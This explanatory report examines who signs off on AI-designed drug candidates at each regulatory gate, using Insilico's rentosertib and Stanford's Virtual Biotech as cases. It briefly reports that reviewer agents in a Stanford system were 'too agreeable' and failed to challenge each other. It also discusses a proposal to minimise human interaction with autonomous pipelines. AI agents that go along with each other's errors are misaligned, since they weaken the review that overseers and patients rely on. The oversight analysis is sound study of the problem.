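# Human review and sign-off at clinical milestones in AI-driven drug discovery

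## Who approves a drug candidate on its way to the first patient

Drug development turns a promising molecule into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It starts in the laboratory, moves through animal studies and then trials in people, and usually takes more than ten years. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Companies have begun to hand the early part of this work to AI systems, which suggest a target for the drug to act on (usually a protein in the body), design molecules to act on it, and sometimes plan the experiments that test them. People still decide whether a patient or volunteer receives the resulting drug.

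They make those decisions at gates, the points where a drug advances, waits for more evidence or stops. A sign-off is a person's or committee's recorded approval at a gate. Different people make the decisions at different gates, and they vary in what they can see and what they can stop.

### One turn of the discovery loop

Long before AI, medicinal chemists worked in a cycle. They proposed a molecule, made it, tested it, analysed the results and then proposed a better one. A discovery loop is the same cycle, except that an AI system proposes the molecules and learns from the results.

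Suppose the target is an enzyme that a tumour needs in order to grow. The system generates thousands of structures that might block the enzyme, predicts how strongly each will bind, how well it will dissolve and how toxic it is likely to be, and proposes the best few dozen. Chemists or a robotic laboratory then make the ones they can, since some are impossible or too expensive to make. Laboratory tests, called assays, show whether each compound blocks the enzyme in a dish, whether it also blocks proteins that the body needs, and how quickly liver cells break it down. The system compares these measurements with its predictions, adjusts its model and proposes the next batch.

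A scientist often reviews the list before anyone orders the chemicals. In a closed loop, nobody reviews it, and one cycle follows another without a person deciding each step.

Inside the loop, a bad molecule is useful because its test results help correct the model. That changes when the company picks one molecule and stops altering it. That molecule is now a candidate, which the company proposes to take towards human trials, and every later safety study concerns that one structure. By then, the loop may have produced both the candidate and most of the case for it, including the reason for choosing the target, the assay results and the comparison with rejected molecules. The next reviewer starts from that material.

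### The gates in order

The sponsor, the company or institution that will be legally responsible for the trials, decides whether to nominate a drug candidate, and no regulator takes part. Typically, a committee of senior scientists and managers reads a summary from the project team that covers how potent and selective the molecule is, how it performed in animal models of the disease, how hard it will be to manufacture and what competitors have. The committee can stop the project for any reason, including money.

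Toxicologists next test the candidate's safety in animals, usually a rodent and a larger species. They give rising doses to learn which organs the drug damages and at what dose, then use the results to work out a starting dose for people. The sponsor judges the results first. According to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, the US application to test a new drug in people must identify the individuals who evaluated these studies and concluded that the trial is reasonably safe, along with their qualifications. A person must still take responsibility for that conclusion, even if an AI system drafted the summary. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the trial's safety, the sponsor must also supply a full tabulation of the data, so a government reviewer can check the summary against it.

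That application is the Investigational New Drug application (IND), which requests permission for a first-in-human trial. This permission is the milestone that matters most for the people who take the drug, and several parties share control over it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the full IND, which takes effect thirty days later unless the agency issues a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial.

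An ethics committee, which in the United States is an institutional review board, has to approve the trial separately. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European edition of an international standard for trials in people, lists what such a committee should read. The list includes:

- the protocol, which is the written plan of the trial
- the consent form and recruitment advertisements
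- any payments to participants
- the investigators' qualifications
- the investigator's brochure, a compilation of the laboratory, animal and human data on the drug.

The guideline recommends that the committee have at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside medical science and one from outside the institution. Only members independent of the sponsor and the investigator should vote. The committee can refuse approval, demand changes, or withdraw its approval from a trial already running. Nobody should enrol before its approval is on record.

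The investigator, usually a doctor, is responsible for the trial at a given site and works from the protocol and brochure that the sponsor provides. Investigators can decline to take part. They can also suspend their involvement later without the sponsor's agreement, though under the guideline they should then explain why in detail. The participant makes the last decision after reading the consent material, should have ample time to ask questions, and may leave at any point without giving a reason.

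The Phase 1 trial that follows usually enrolls 20 to 80 patients or healthy volunteers, according to the eCFR's *Phases of an investigation*. It mainly tests how the body handles the drug and which side effects appear as the dose rises. Typically, a small group receives one dose level, and someone reviews that group's results before the next group receives a higher dose.

After Phase 1, the sponsor's committee reviews the results and decides whether to pay for Phase 2, a controlled study of whether the drug works in patients, usually no more than several hundred. If an IND is already in effect, under the eCFR a new study may begin once the sponsor has submitted the protocol to the FDA and the ethics board has approved it, in either order. The FDA does not have to reply, and any comments it sends are advisory unless they come with a clinical hold.

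According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the agency's review of Phase 1 submissions focuses on safety. Its review of Phase 2 and 3 submissions also covers the scientific quality of the trials and the likelihood that they will yield data that can support marketing approval.

After Phase 2, a Phase 3 trial enrols several hundred to several thousand participants and is usually the sponsor's largest expense in the programme. The same legal conditions apply. The sponsor may also appoint an independent data monitoring committee, as in some earlier trials. The committee periodically reviews safety data and signs of benefit during the trial and recommends whether the sponsor should continue, modify or stop it, but has no power to stop the trial.

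The last step is the marketing application. The sponsor decides whether to file it, and the regulator reviews the accumulated record of animal studies, manufacturing and human trials. In the US, this is the only point in the sequence where the FDA must explicitly approve the drug before the next step can begin.

### Science, business, law and consent

People use the word "approved" for all of these decisions, though they have little in common. A scientific judgement is about whether something is true, for instance that blocking a particular enzyme slows a particular tumour, or that a given dose is safe in dogs. A business decision is about whether the next trial is worth its cost. Sponsors' committees make both in the same meeting, and the two can conflict. A committee may drop a scientifically sound candidate because a competitor is two years ahead, or continue with a doubtful one because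 the company has nothing else to show its investors.

Legal permission to test a drug in people is narrow in scope. When a company announces that the FDA has cleared its AI-designed drug for human testing, the agency has usually found no reason to hold the trial. Its Phase 1 review centres on safety, so clearance does not mean the FDA has judged whether the system chose the right target, though outsiders could easily assume it does.

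A participant who consents to a trial decides whether to accept its risks, and no committee can make that decision for a competent adult. The participant does not certify the science and is in no position to. The quality of the consent depends on the people who developed and reviewed the drug, because they describe the risks. If the sponsor's scientists have misunderstood how the drug works, the consent form will contain the same misunderstanding.

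### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI oversight use two phrases for where a person stands relative to a system. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a step before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person monitors it and can intervene. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give an example of each from clinical trials. When an AI system screens potential participants for eligibility, a researcher reviews its selections, which puts the researcher in the loop. When a system processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the difficult ones to staff, the staff are on the loop. (They also describe a human in command, who keeps ultimate authority over the system. A sponsor's senior management comes closest to that.)

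In discovery, a chemist who picks which proposed molecules to make is in the loop, and a scientist who monitors a closed loop and can halt it is on the loop. The same distinction applies at the later gates, but there it describes a reviewer's control over whether a sponsor's drug programme moves forward, whatever mix of people and software runs the programme.

| Step | Who must approve first | Who watches and can intervene |
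|---|---|---|
| Next batch of molecules in a closed loop | Nobody | Laboratory scientists |
| Candidate nomination | Sponsor's committee | Nobody outside the company |
| Animal safety studies | Sponsor | Toxicologists running the studies |
| First-in-human trial | Sponsor, ethics committee, investigator, each participant | FDA, through a clinical hold |
| Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials | The same parties, for each new trial | FDA; a data monitoring committee, by advising the sponsor |
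| Marketing | Sponsor files, FDA approves | FDA, once the drug is on sale |

The FDA is in the right-hand column for most of the sequence, even though Kandikatla and Radeljić reserve the on-the-loop arrangement for low-risk systems and a first dose in a human is hardly low-risk. However, the thirty-day wait gives the agency a chance to intervene before anyone takes the drug, and the ethics committee, the investigator and the participant must each agree beforehand. Those parties may be counting on the FDA to have endorsed the trial, but the rules do not require it to do so.

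Kandikatla and Radeljić caution that putting a human in the loop does not by itself settle who is accountable for a decision. They cite earlier work on the "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began inside a system they could not inspect.

### A test for a meaningful check

*VITAL*, a framework for validating AI agents in clinical development (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), treats human oversight as effective only if the reviewer knows enough, can stop the step, and has time to do so while the harm can still be averted or limited. If any of these conditions is missing, the sign-off is a formality, even when a senior person gives it.

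They reason that what a reviewer can catch or control depends on when the review happens. Someone who sees only the final recommendation can reject it if it looks implausible. But if the system failed to retrieve an important study at the start, and the review screen does not show what it retrieved, the recommendation may look sensible and give the reviewer no reason to object. A person who reviews earlier, by approving the plan, has little control over what the system does afterwards.

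The authors come mostly from companies that develop drugs, run trials or build AI hardware. They arrived at this condition by reviewing the literature, comparing existing standards and interviewing 18 experts. They did not test experimentally whether reviews that meet it catch more errors. Their worked examples begin after discovery, with tasks such as choosing trial sites. The condition seems general enough to apply to candidate nomination too, but this extends their argument.

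The test gives uneven results when applied to the gates above. Participants have complete authority over their own involvement but by far the least information. A data monitoring committee may know more than anyone about how the people in a trial are doing, but it can only advise. The ethics committee can block a trial, but the standard package it receives contains a brochure rather than the full tables behind it, though the committee may ask for more.

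On paper, the FDA looks like the strongest check, since it receives the tabulated animal data and can halt a trial. One ground for a halt is a misleading or materially incomplete brochure, which the FDA is the outside party best placed to notice. But thirty days is not long to review a drug with an unfamiliar mechanism, and once dosing begins the agency learns of problems second-hand. Under the eCFR, a sponsor has up to seven calendar days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, so if a trial doses new people every few days, the FDA may intervene too late. The people who can act in time are the sponsor and the investigator. Under the European Medicines Agency's guideline, the investigator should report serious adverse events to the sponsor immediately. In a blinded trial, however, investigators do not know who received the drug, although they must be able to break the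 code in an emergency.

### Where the reviewer's evidence comes from

All of this would also apply to a drug proposed by a human chemist. An AI-run discovery loop raises a further question that the three conditions leave open, which is whether the reviewer's evidence is independent of the system that proposed the drug.

An AI system may pick the target from published papers, design the molecule, choose which assays to run and draft the document that compares the candidate with its rivals. Nearly all the nomination committee's information has then passed through the system under review. If the system overlooked a paper showing that the target also matters in the heart, the omission will probably affect the choice of target, the choice of assays and the summary. Even with full authority, a thorough file and a week to read it, the committee gains little by reading more carefully. Automation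 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other available evidence should have led to its rejection, makes the problem worse, but even a suspicious committee can judge the candidate only from the information it is given.

The existing safeguards mostly concern people's independence. Ethics committee members with ties to the sponsor or the investigator should not vote, and committees whose work could affect participants' safety should manage their conflicts of interest. These rules are good, but they do not stop an independent member from relying on a brochure whose account of the drug's mechanism came from the AI system that proposed the drug.

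Evidence about a drug candidate can be more or less independent of the AI system that designed it, so it helps to ask separately who made a measurement, who chose to make it and who interpreted it. In an animal study, the measurement itself is about as independent as possible, because a rat's liver reacts to a compound in the same way whatever designed it. But toxicologists choose the species partly by whether its version of the drug's target resembles the human one, and they may set the starting dose partly from what they expect the drug to do. If both choices rest on the system's account of the target, and nobody has checked that account by other means, the animals can come through unharmed because of the same mistake that produced the candidate.

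## Insilico Medicine: a plan for an autonomous pipeline and the record of rentosertib

Insilico Medicine builds AI software for drug discovery and uses it to develop its own drugs. Its staff have published a plan for a system that would run most of the process from a single typed request. They have also published papers on rentosertib, which came out of the company's existing software and has reached mid-stage trials as a treatment for a fatal lung disease. The plan assumes that people can step back from most of the work. The rentosertib papers describe a programme in which people chose, filtered and corrected at many points, and in which most of the evidence for the drug came from the company that wanted to advance it.

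### A candidate from one typed request

Zhavoronkov, Gennert and Shi (2026), in *From Prompt to Drug*, imagine a scientist typing "Design a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis" and getting back a tested candidate and plans for its clinical trials. A controlling AI model writes the research plan and creates teams of agents to carry it out. Biology agents read the literature, run experiments in automated laboratories and nominate targets. Chemistry agents design molecules for the chosen target and rank them by how tightly they should bind, how easy they would be to make and how the body would process them. Clinical-planning models, including Insilico's own trial-outcome predictor, look for the patients and trial designs most likely to give a positive result. After each important result, the controller compares the programme with competitors' work and revises the plan if necessary.

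Nobody has built the whole system. The paper argues that the parts exist or are in development, but acknowledges their limits at the time of writing. Agents could handle biomedical research only within predefined tasks. Robotic laboratories could make small molecules by simple routes but struggled with reactions that need low temperatures or protection from air. Language models sometimes invented protein interactions or synthetic routes. Errors could also accumulate, since a wrong prediction about a protein's shape leads to molecules designed for the wrong shape, and then to a trial planned around those molecules.

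The authors work for Insilico and Eli Lilly, a large drug company, and Zhavoronkov is Insilico's chief executive. Insilico sells the kind of software the plan requires, so the authors' admissions about what went wrong deserve more weight than their forecasts.

The paper argues that "human interaction with the system should be minimized to avoid errors, biases, and downtime". Its most concrete argument is about downtime. A chemist following up a promising molecule today may use five different programs to search for similar compounds, rank them, order them, request tests and analyse the results. Few chemists know all of these tools, so they wait for colleagues. A controller that passed results from one tool to the next would remove the waiting. The paper also proposes having humanoid robots operate older laboratory equipment through long shifts, an arrangement it calls "humanoid-in-the-loop".

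On bias, the paper predicts that an automated system will search areas of chemistry and biology that people neglect. That seems plausible, since scientists do return to familiar targets. But the paper doesn't report how often human intervention introduces errors compared with how often it catches them, and the case for removing people depends on that ratio.

### Whether the plan leaves people able to use a veto

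Zhavoronkov and colleagues also argue for human control in the same article. They accept that nobody can transfer accountability or legal responsibility to an AI system. They want operators to be able to evaluate, pause, modify or veto its decisions, at least in the near term and especially where patients are affected. They also want a person in the loop at high-stakes handovers to patients or regulators, and a machine-readable record of the data, software versions and reasoning behind each output.

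The two positions can fit together as a division of labour. Inside the discovery loop, the system makes thousands of small choices, and laboratory tests soon expose many of the bad ones. It makes sense to automate those choices but have people decide whether to give the drug to a person, because that decision is rare and nobody can reverse it.

Under the plan, the person with the veto at the handover might know too little to use it well. Burugupalli and colleagues included knowledge, along with authority and time, among their conditions for effective oversight, and scientists acquire much of that knowledge by doing the work. A chemist who has watched many related molecules fail has some idea of how the next one might fail. The person with the veto would have watched very little of the work and would depend on the system's record. Even a complete record mainly helps an investigator trace an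 error after someone suspects one.

Some decisions that matter to patients are also made long before clinical trials. Zhavoronkov and colleagues warn that AI tools can miss the different roles a gene plays in different cell types if the training data do not capture them. The system would make such a mistake when picking the target, perhaps years before the first volunteer is dosed, at a stage they would like to run with few people. By the time the decision reaches the checkpoint, the company has spent most of its preclinical budget on that target. A pause also causes the downtime that the system is meant to eliminate, so whoever calls for one will need a good reason and may not have the information to supply it.

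Their first reason for keeping people is that models still make mistakes and correct themselves poorly. That reason weakens as models improve, and the phrase "near-term" suggests that the authors expect it to. Their second reason, that the law needs someone to hold responsible, would apply even to a perfect system. If only the second reason remains, the person at the gate is there mainly to take responsibility, which is the "moral crumple zone" that Kandikatla and Radeljić described.

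The paper proposes one safeguard that does not depend on a reviewer's alertness. Before anyone uses a controller to develop treatments for people, developers would validate each step separately on a sufficiently large set of approved drugs. This would be slow, and the paper calls it a bottleneck. It would also only partly address the paper's concern about accumulating errors, because steps that work well individually can still fail in sequence.

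### How Insilico chose the target

Rentosertib shows how much of this a company has done in practice. It was developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), the disease in the example prompt, in which scar tissue gradually replaces working lung. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) puts median survival without treatment at two to three years. The two long-established drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the disease but do not stop it.

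The Insilico team began by giving PandaOmics, the company's target-finding software, molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients, along with publications, grant applications and clinical trial records. Several models scored each gene in different ways, and the software combined the scores into a ranking. TNIK ranked first among the final five candidates. It is a kinase, an enzyme that switches other proteins on or off by attaching a phosphate group to them.

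People had already narrowed the field by selecting a scoring setup for kinases and filtering for protein class, novelty and whether a small molecule could plausibly block the protein. TNIK therefore came first among druggable kinases that were relatively new to the disease, not among all possible targets. The restrictions are sensible for a company that wants a pill it can patent, but they are partly business choices. Ren and colleagues do not identify who made them, and they do not explain in the main text why TNIK was chosen over the other four targets or where it would have ranked without the filters.

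Cancer researchers had already made drugs that block TNIK and had published its crystal structure. Other groups had linked it to several of the signalling pathways that drive scarring, and one older TNIK inhibitor had reduced a scarring-related change in lung cancer cells. The new idea was to pursue TNIK as a target in IPF. The novelty filter makes a reviewer's job harder, because newer targets have less outside evidence to check the software's reasoning against.

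Insilico validated the ranking method with what it calls a time machine approach. It trained the models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies took up afterwards. This is a fair test of whether the software can anticipate the industry, but most targets that companies take up fail, so predicting them is weak evidence that the targets work. Ren and colleagues, for example, open by noting that earlier IPF targets failed in patients.

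They also report that other research "independently predicted" TNIK's involvement in ageing, but they cite a study that they elsewhere list as part of Insilico's own AI pipeline. Insilico's later cell study, *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent*, describes the ageing analysis as part of how the company found and prioritised TNIK. A second output from the same platform is not independent confirmation, but a committee member reading the summary would have to follow the references to notice this.

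Better evidence came from a laboratory experiment that did not depend on the ranking or on the drug. The researchers used short pieces of RNA to reduce the amount of TNIK in a line of lung cancer cells, and the cells then showed less of the change associated with scarring. In an existing dataset of individual lung cells, they also found more TNIK activity in several cell types from fibrotic lungs than from healthy ones, but this alone cannot show whether TNIK causes the scarring or responds to it.

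### How the first molecules became a drug

People also set the requirements for the drug's chemistry. The team chose to target the pocket where TNIK normally holds ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate. They required the drug to form a hydrogen bond with a specific amino acid there. They told the software to favour molecules that reached into a greasy cavity behind the pocket, because that cavity varies more between kinases than the pocket does, so a drug that fills it is less likely to block the wrong ones.

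Within those limits, Insilico's Chemistry42 software ran thirty generative models in parallel and shared their proposed structures and scores among them, so that each model could build on the best results. The laboratory then made and tested compounds selected for novelty, ease of synthesis and general suitability as drugs. Ren and colleagues do not specify whether chemists or software selected them, and their account of the results does not give the number of compounds made. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how efficient the software was or how many alternatives the eventual candidate outperformed.

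The first leads bound TNIK tightly, at nanomolar concentrations, but were otherwise poor drugs. Human and mouse liver preparations broke them down quickly. They also barely dissolved in water and inhibited the liver enzymes that clear many other medicines, which risks dangerous interactions. A round of optimisation aimed at these problems produced INS018_055, later named rentosertib.

The 2024 paper does not specify which changes in that round came from chemists and which from software. Two years later, Zhavoronkov and colleagues write that, in Insilico's experience, generative models sometimes proposed structures that nobody could make or that contradicted what chemists already knew about related compounds, so experts had to filter them. In other cases, chemists improved a molecule by hand, for example its solubility or its resistance to metabolism, and here they cite the company's chemistry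 paper on TNIK inhibitors. Poor solubility and fast metabolism were two of the main faults in the first leads, so chemists seem to have made at least some of the changes that turned a good binder into a usable drug, even if the software did much of the rest.

The prompt-to-drug plan would minimise this kind of human interaction. In the rentosertib project, experts caught errors in the middle of the loop, well before any patient-facing checkpoint. The chemistry dates from around 2020, however, and newer software might fix such faults unaided. We cannot tell from the rentosertib record whether it would.

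An outside contractor later tested the drug against 430 kinases, and the team examined the 42 most affected more closely. TNIK was the most sensitive, losing half its activity at 31 nanomolar. But the drug also inhibited several other kinases at concentrations below one micromolar, including TGFBR1 and DDR1, which have their own roles in scarring. Ren and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and for a patient it may be one. But it makes PandaOmics harder to judge. A successful trial would support the molecule more firmly than the choice of TNIK as its target, because some of the benefit could come from the other kinases.

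### When chemists' ratings train the generator

Insilico also has a scheme called ReLEHF, in which chemists rate the molecules that the generator proposes, and the ratings train it to propose molecules they would rate more highly. Chatbot developers similarly train models on people's preferences between two answers.

Experienced chemists recognise an unstable or unmakeable structure at a glance, often without being able to state the rule. Their ratings transfer some of that judgement to the software and should reduce the number of hopeless proposals. The drawback appears later, when the company asks expert chemists whether a candidate looks good.

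Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator produces 1,000 molecules, of which 100 are worth developing. If chemists approve 80% of the good ones and 20% of the rest, they approve 80 good molecules and 180 bad ones. Good molecules then make up about 31% of those approved, compared with 10% of those generated.

If the company then trains the generator to produce only molecules like the 260 that the chemists approved, about 31% of its output will be good, which is an improvement. But if the same chemists review that output, they will approve almost all of it because it has the features they like, so the share will stay at about 31%. A reviewer who was just as accurate but judged by unrelated criteria would approve 64 of the 80 good molecules and 36 of the 180 bad ones, raising the share to 64%.

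In practice the loss would be smaller, since chemists disagree with each other and new test results arrive between the rating and the review. The expert's impression that a molecule looks like a good drug becomes less informative, even when it comes from a colleague who shares the raters' training and habits. A nomination committee would need to know whose ratings shaped the generator to judge how much a chemist's endorsement adds.

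ReLEHF also changes the argument about bias, because an automated pipeline that learned from human preferences retains them. The preferences move from a named person's decisions into the model's settings, where a later reviewer is less likely to look for them.

There is no sign that ReLEHF shaped rentosertib. Ren and colleagues describe models that learned from computed scores and from each other, and they do not mention chemists' ratings. A milder version of the problem could still arise if the chemists who filtered and repaired the molecules also advised the committee that chose among them.

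### Nomination and the first human doses

Insilico's nomination of rentosertib as its candidate is the least publicly documented decision gate in the drug's development. Ren and colleagues report that going from target discovery to nomination took roughly eighteen months, but they do not identify who chose rentosertib, what the selection criteria were or which other molecules were considered.

Even the eighteen months are hard to check, because the paper gives no start or end date. *Methods of Inhibiting Kinases* (Aliper, Aladinskiy and Zavoronkovs, 2020), a patent application filed on 20 February 2020, describes compounds that block TNIK or a related kinase, so Insilico was working on the target by then. The New Zealand ethics reference for the Phase 1 trial dates from 2021. These dates are consistent with the company's figure but do not confirm it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions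 Pharmaceutical Development*, a review of the field, repeats the eighteen months along with an estimated cost of about $150,000, and cautions that both numbers come from the industry.

In Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*, Insilico puts the average time from starting a project to nominating a candidate at 13 months across its programmes, against 2.5 to 4 years for the industry. That is a large saving of time if the comparison is fair, but a company that accepts weaker evidence will also nominate sooner. Judging the quality of the candidates will require trial results from enough of them, and the record of AI-discovered drugs as a group is still short.

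The animal evidence is easier to inspect. In mice with chemically scarred lungs, two weeks of treatment reduced the scarred area by more than half at the lowest dose and by more than three-quarters at the two higher doses. Outside contract laboratories ran the main animal experiments and made the measurements, but Insilico commissioned the work and interpreted the results. The toxicology studies would have mattered more to anyone approving a first dose in people. In their closing discussion, Ren and colleagues describe the drug's safety profile in those studies as favourable, but they do not present the studies among their main results.

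The first people to receive rentosertib were healthy volunteers in Australia. Each had a single intravenous dose of 100 micrograms in a Phase 0 study, which uses a tiny dose to learn how the body handles a drug. A Phase 1 trial followed in New Zealand and another in China. A different ethics committee approved each study. The paper names the committees but does not describe what they read about the drug's origins or the software. Because the trials took place outside the United States, Insilico did not need an IND to run them.

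The New Zealand trial had two parts. In the first, 40 volunteers received one dose of the drug or a placebo, with successive groups taking 10, 30, 60, 90 and 120 milligrams. In the second, 24 volunteers took 30, 60 or 120 milligrams or a placebo every day for a week. Three-quarters of each group received the drug. The two parts as described include 64 volunteers, 14 fewer than the total of 78 given in the paper.

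The drug reached its peak level in the blood within an hour or two on an empty stomach and did not build up over seven days. Side effects such as headache were mild and resolved. Eight people across the two Phase 1 trials had flu-like illnesses, seven of them in China during a wave of COVID-19, and two of the seven were taking the placebo. These results reasonably supported moving on to patients, but they could reveal little about harm that takes more than a week to appear, or about how the drug behaves in sick people who take other medicines.

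### What the Phase 2a trial found

The Phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients with IPF at 22 sites in China, according to Insilico Medicine. (An earlier Fierce Biotech report, *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, lists 21 sites.) The trial's main purpose was to assess safety and tolerability. The researchers randomly divided the patients into four groups of about eighteen. One group took 30 milligrams of rentosertib once a day, the second 30 milligrams twice a day, the third 60 milligrams once a day, and the fourth a placebo. Treatment lasted twelve weeks, and patients could continue their standard medicines.

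Most of the publicity concerned lung function, which the researchers measured as forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. AJMC's *AI derived therapy for IPF shows potential in phase 2a trial* gives the figures from the paper that Xu and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025:

| Group | Mean change over 12 weeks | 95% confidence interval |
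|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | +98.4 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |
| Placebo | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to 75.6 ml |

The interval for the 60-milligram group lies entirely above zero, which is evidence that these patients improved on their own starting point, but not that they did better than the placebo group. Their average was 118.7 ml higher than the placebo group's. The two intervals extend about 87.5 and 95.9 ml either side of their averages. Combining them in the usual way for independent groups (the square root of the sum of the squares) gives a margin of about 130 ml, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −11 to 248 ml. This calculation is rough, and an analysis that adjusted for differences between patients might produce a narrower range, but it suggests that the result is promising and that a trial of this size could not establish it.

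Secondary accounts have already confused this distinction. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* presents the 98.4 ml as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, when it is the change within one treated group. That group, which took 60 milligrams, also had the most favourable result of the three. A second group took the same daily total in two doses, so its result also matters in judging whether the drug works.

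AJMC reports that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive, although patients in the 60-milligram group said their coughing improved. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review, notes that blood levels of some proteins linked to scarring also fell in that group, but it still treats the drug's efficacy as unconfirmed.

The safety results showed a problem that Phase 1 had not. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from Peking Union Medical College Hospital, where the lead investigator works, reports that diarrhoea and liver abnormalities each affected 14.8% of patients and resolved when they stopped taking the drug. That percentage corresponds to eight of 54 people, and about 54 received rentosertib, so it probably excludes the placebo group. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes liver toxicity and diarrhoea as rare, which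 is hard to reconcile with a rate of about one patient in seven.

It is unclear how much of this rentosertib caused. Nintedanib can cause diarrhoea and raise liver enzymes on its own, and patients were allowed to keep taking it. Groups of eighteen are too small to separate the two drugs' effects confidently. If the combination is the problem, doctors would need to know before prescribing the two together. The liver findings emerged only in a longer study of patients taking other medicines, after the work of the software and the chemists, the animal studies and a week of dosing in healthy volunteers.

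Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that the researchers acknowledged most of these limits, including the small groups, the short follow-up, the withdrawals and having participants only in China. In groups this small, a few withdrawals can distort the results. If three of eighteen people leave because of side effects, the average for the rest may overstate the drug's benefit. In the company's announcement, the lead investigator also cautioned about the size of the groups.

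### Where the programme stands

In 2024, Ren and colleagues described two Phase 2 trials as under way: the trial in China and a US trial of the same length, planned for 60 adults. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, published in 2026, lists the Chinese trial as complete and the US trial as still to be conducted. The two accounts conflict on the US trial, and the more recent one implies that testing of rentosertib in a different population has moved slowly.

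*Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment*, an undated Drug Discovery News article that appeared after the trial results, reports that Insilico's Zhavoronkov planned to begin a Phase 3 trial "later this year". It is unclear whether that trial had started by October 2026. PUMCH notes that the FDA has granted rentosertib orphan designation, which gives companies financial incentives to develop drugs for rare diseases and is separate from approval. The investigators asked for longer Phase 2 or Phase 3 trials in a larger and more varied group of patients from around the world.

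## Virtual Biotech, Co-Scientist and Robin: what people do when agents propose the treatment

During rentosertib's development, chemists filtered and repaired molecules that software had proposed. Several research groups have since given more of the scientific reasoning to agents, which read the literature, choose a treatment and interpret the results. Stanford's Virtual Biotech handles the widest range of tasks, from judging targets to explaining failed trials, but nobody has made or tested the cancer treatment it proposed. Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, have proposed drugs that people then tested on human cells.

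### How Virtual Biotech divides the work

Virtual Biotech organises its AI agents like a drug company. *The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a chief scientific officer agent that takes a person's question, splits it into tasks and delegates them to specialist agents. These specialists may work on human genetics, drug safety or clinical trials, each with its own databases and tools. According to Stanford's project website, a reviewer agent evaluates the methods and claims and asks for more analysis where the evidence is incomplete. The chief scientific officer agent then combines the results into a report.

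People choose the question and decide what to do with the report. James Zou, the Stanford professor who leads the project, told the student newspaper that human experts guided the agents towards disease areas and promising targets (Chan, 2026, *AI-powered biotech could shave years off of drug discovery*).

The reviewer agent does the job of a sceptical colleague at a company, but it may not be sceptical enough. Zou's group earlier built the Virtual Lab, a smaller team of agents that included a critic. Its lead author, Kyle Swanson, said the agents sometimes failed to challenge each other and were "too agreeable", according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026). A reviewer agent that runs on the same language model as the specialists would probably also miss some of the same mistakes they do, and any mistake it misses passes to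 the next step.

### Reading 55,984 clinical trials

In their largest experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the agents to search records of 55,984 clinical trials for features that distinguish successful drugs from failures. Collecting the trial results by hand would be slow because some are in public registries, some in journals and some only in company announcements.

The system started 37,075 agents and assigned each a trial, according to *Mają 37 tys. pracowników. Nie zatrudniają ani jednego człowieka* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Each agent looked for results in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, and if it found none, it searched for a journal article and then looked elsewhere. It had to work out whether the trial had met its goal, collect data on side effects and enter everything in a standard form.

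This took about six hours. A single agent would have needed about 1,839 hours, or roughly three minutes per trial. A person who spent ten minutes checking each of the 37,075 entries would need more than 6,000 hours, about three years of full-time work, so nobody is likely to check them all. A random sample of 400 should be enough to estimate the error rate to within about two percentage points if 5% of the entries are wrong, and one person could check that many in two weeks.

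The kind of error matters as much as the rate. If the agents misread outcomes at random, any real difference between good and bad targets would look smaller. Errors that favour one kind of target could create a difference that doesn't exist. For example, an agent might classify an ambiguous early trial as a success because it has read that the drug later reached the market. If well-known drugs tend to have one kind of target, that kind will look better than it is.

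Zou told Chan that the team picked several key findings and that a PhD-level expert reproduced each of them. This is a useful check on the calculations, but it may not test the data, because an expert who started from the agents' table of outcomes would reproduce its errors too. The team also chose which findings to check, so the successes don't give an error rate for the rest.

### What the pattern is worth at a gate

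The agents linked each trial to the gene for the drug's target and then scored the gene. They devised two scores themselves, according to Infosalus' *Una empresa de biotecnología sin laboratorios ni empleados humanos*. Both use single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is in individual cells. The first, cell-type specificity, is high when a gene is active mainly in one type of cell. The second, bimodality, is high when a gene is either on or off and low when its activity varies by degrees.

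Zhang and colleagues report that drugs aimed at cell-type-specific genes were 40% more likely to progress from Phase 1 to Phase 2, were 48% more likely to reach the market, and had 32% lower rates of adverse events. Business Today gives the same figures for drugs whose targets are both specific and switch-like. A committee would need to know which definition produced the figures before using the finding.

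These are relative differences. Suppose that 10% of drugs with less specific targets reach the market, in line with the usual 90% failure rate. If "48% more likely" compares probabilities, 14.8% of drugs with specific targets would reach it. If it compares odds, as the results of many statistical models do, the figure would be about 14.1%. Either way, around 85 of every 100 drugs with specific targets would still fail. The distinction matters more for Phase 1. From a starting rate of 50%, "40% more likely" means 70% if it compares probabilities but only 58% if it compares odds.

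An advantage of this size could be valuable to a company choosing among dozens of programmes. It is weak evidence about any one drug.

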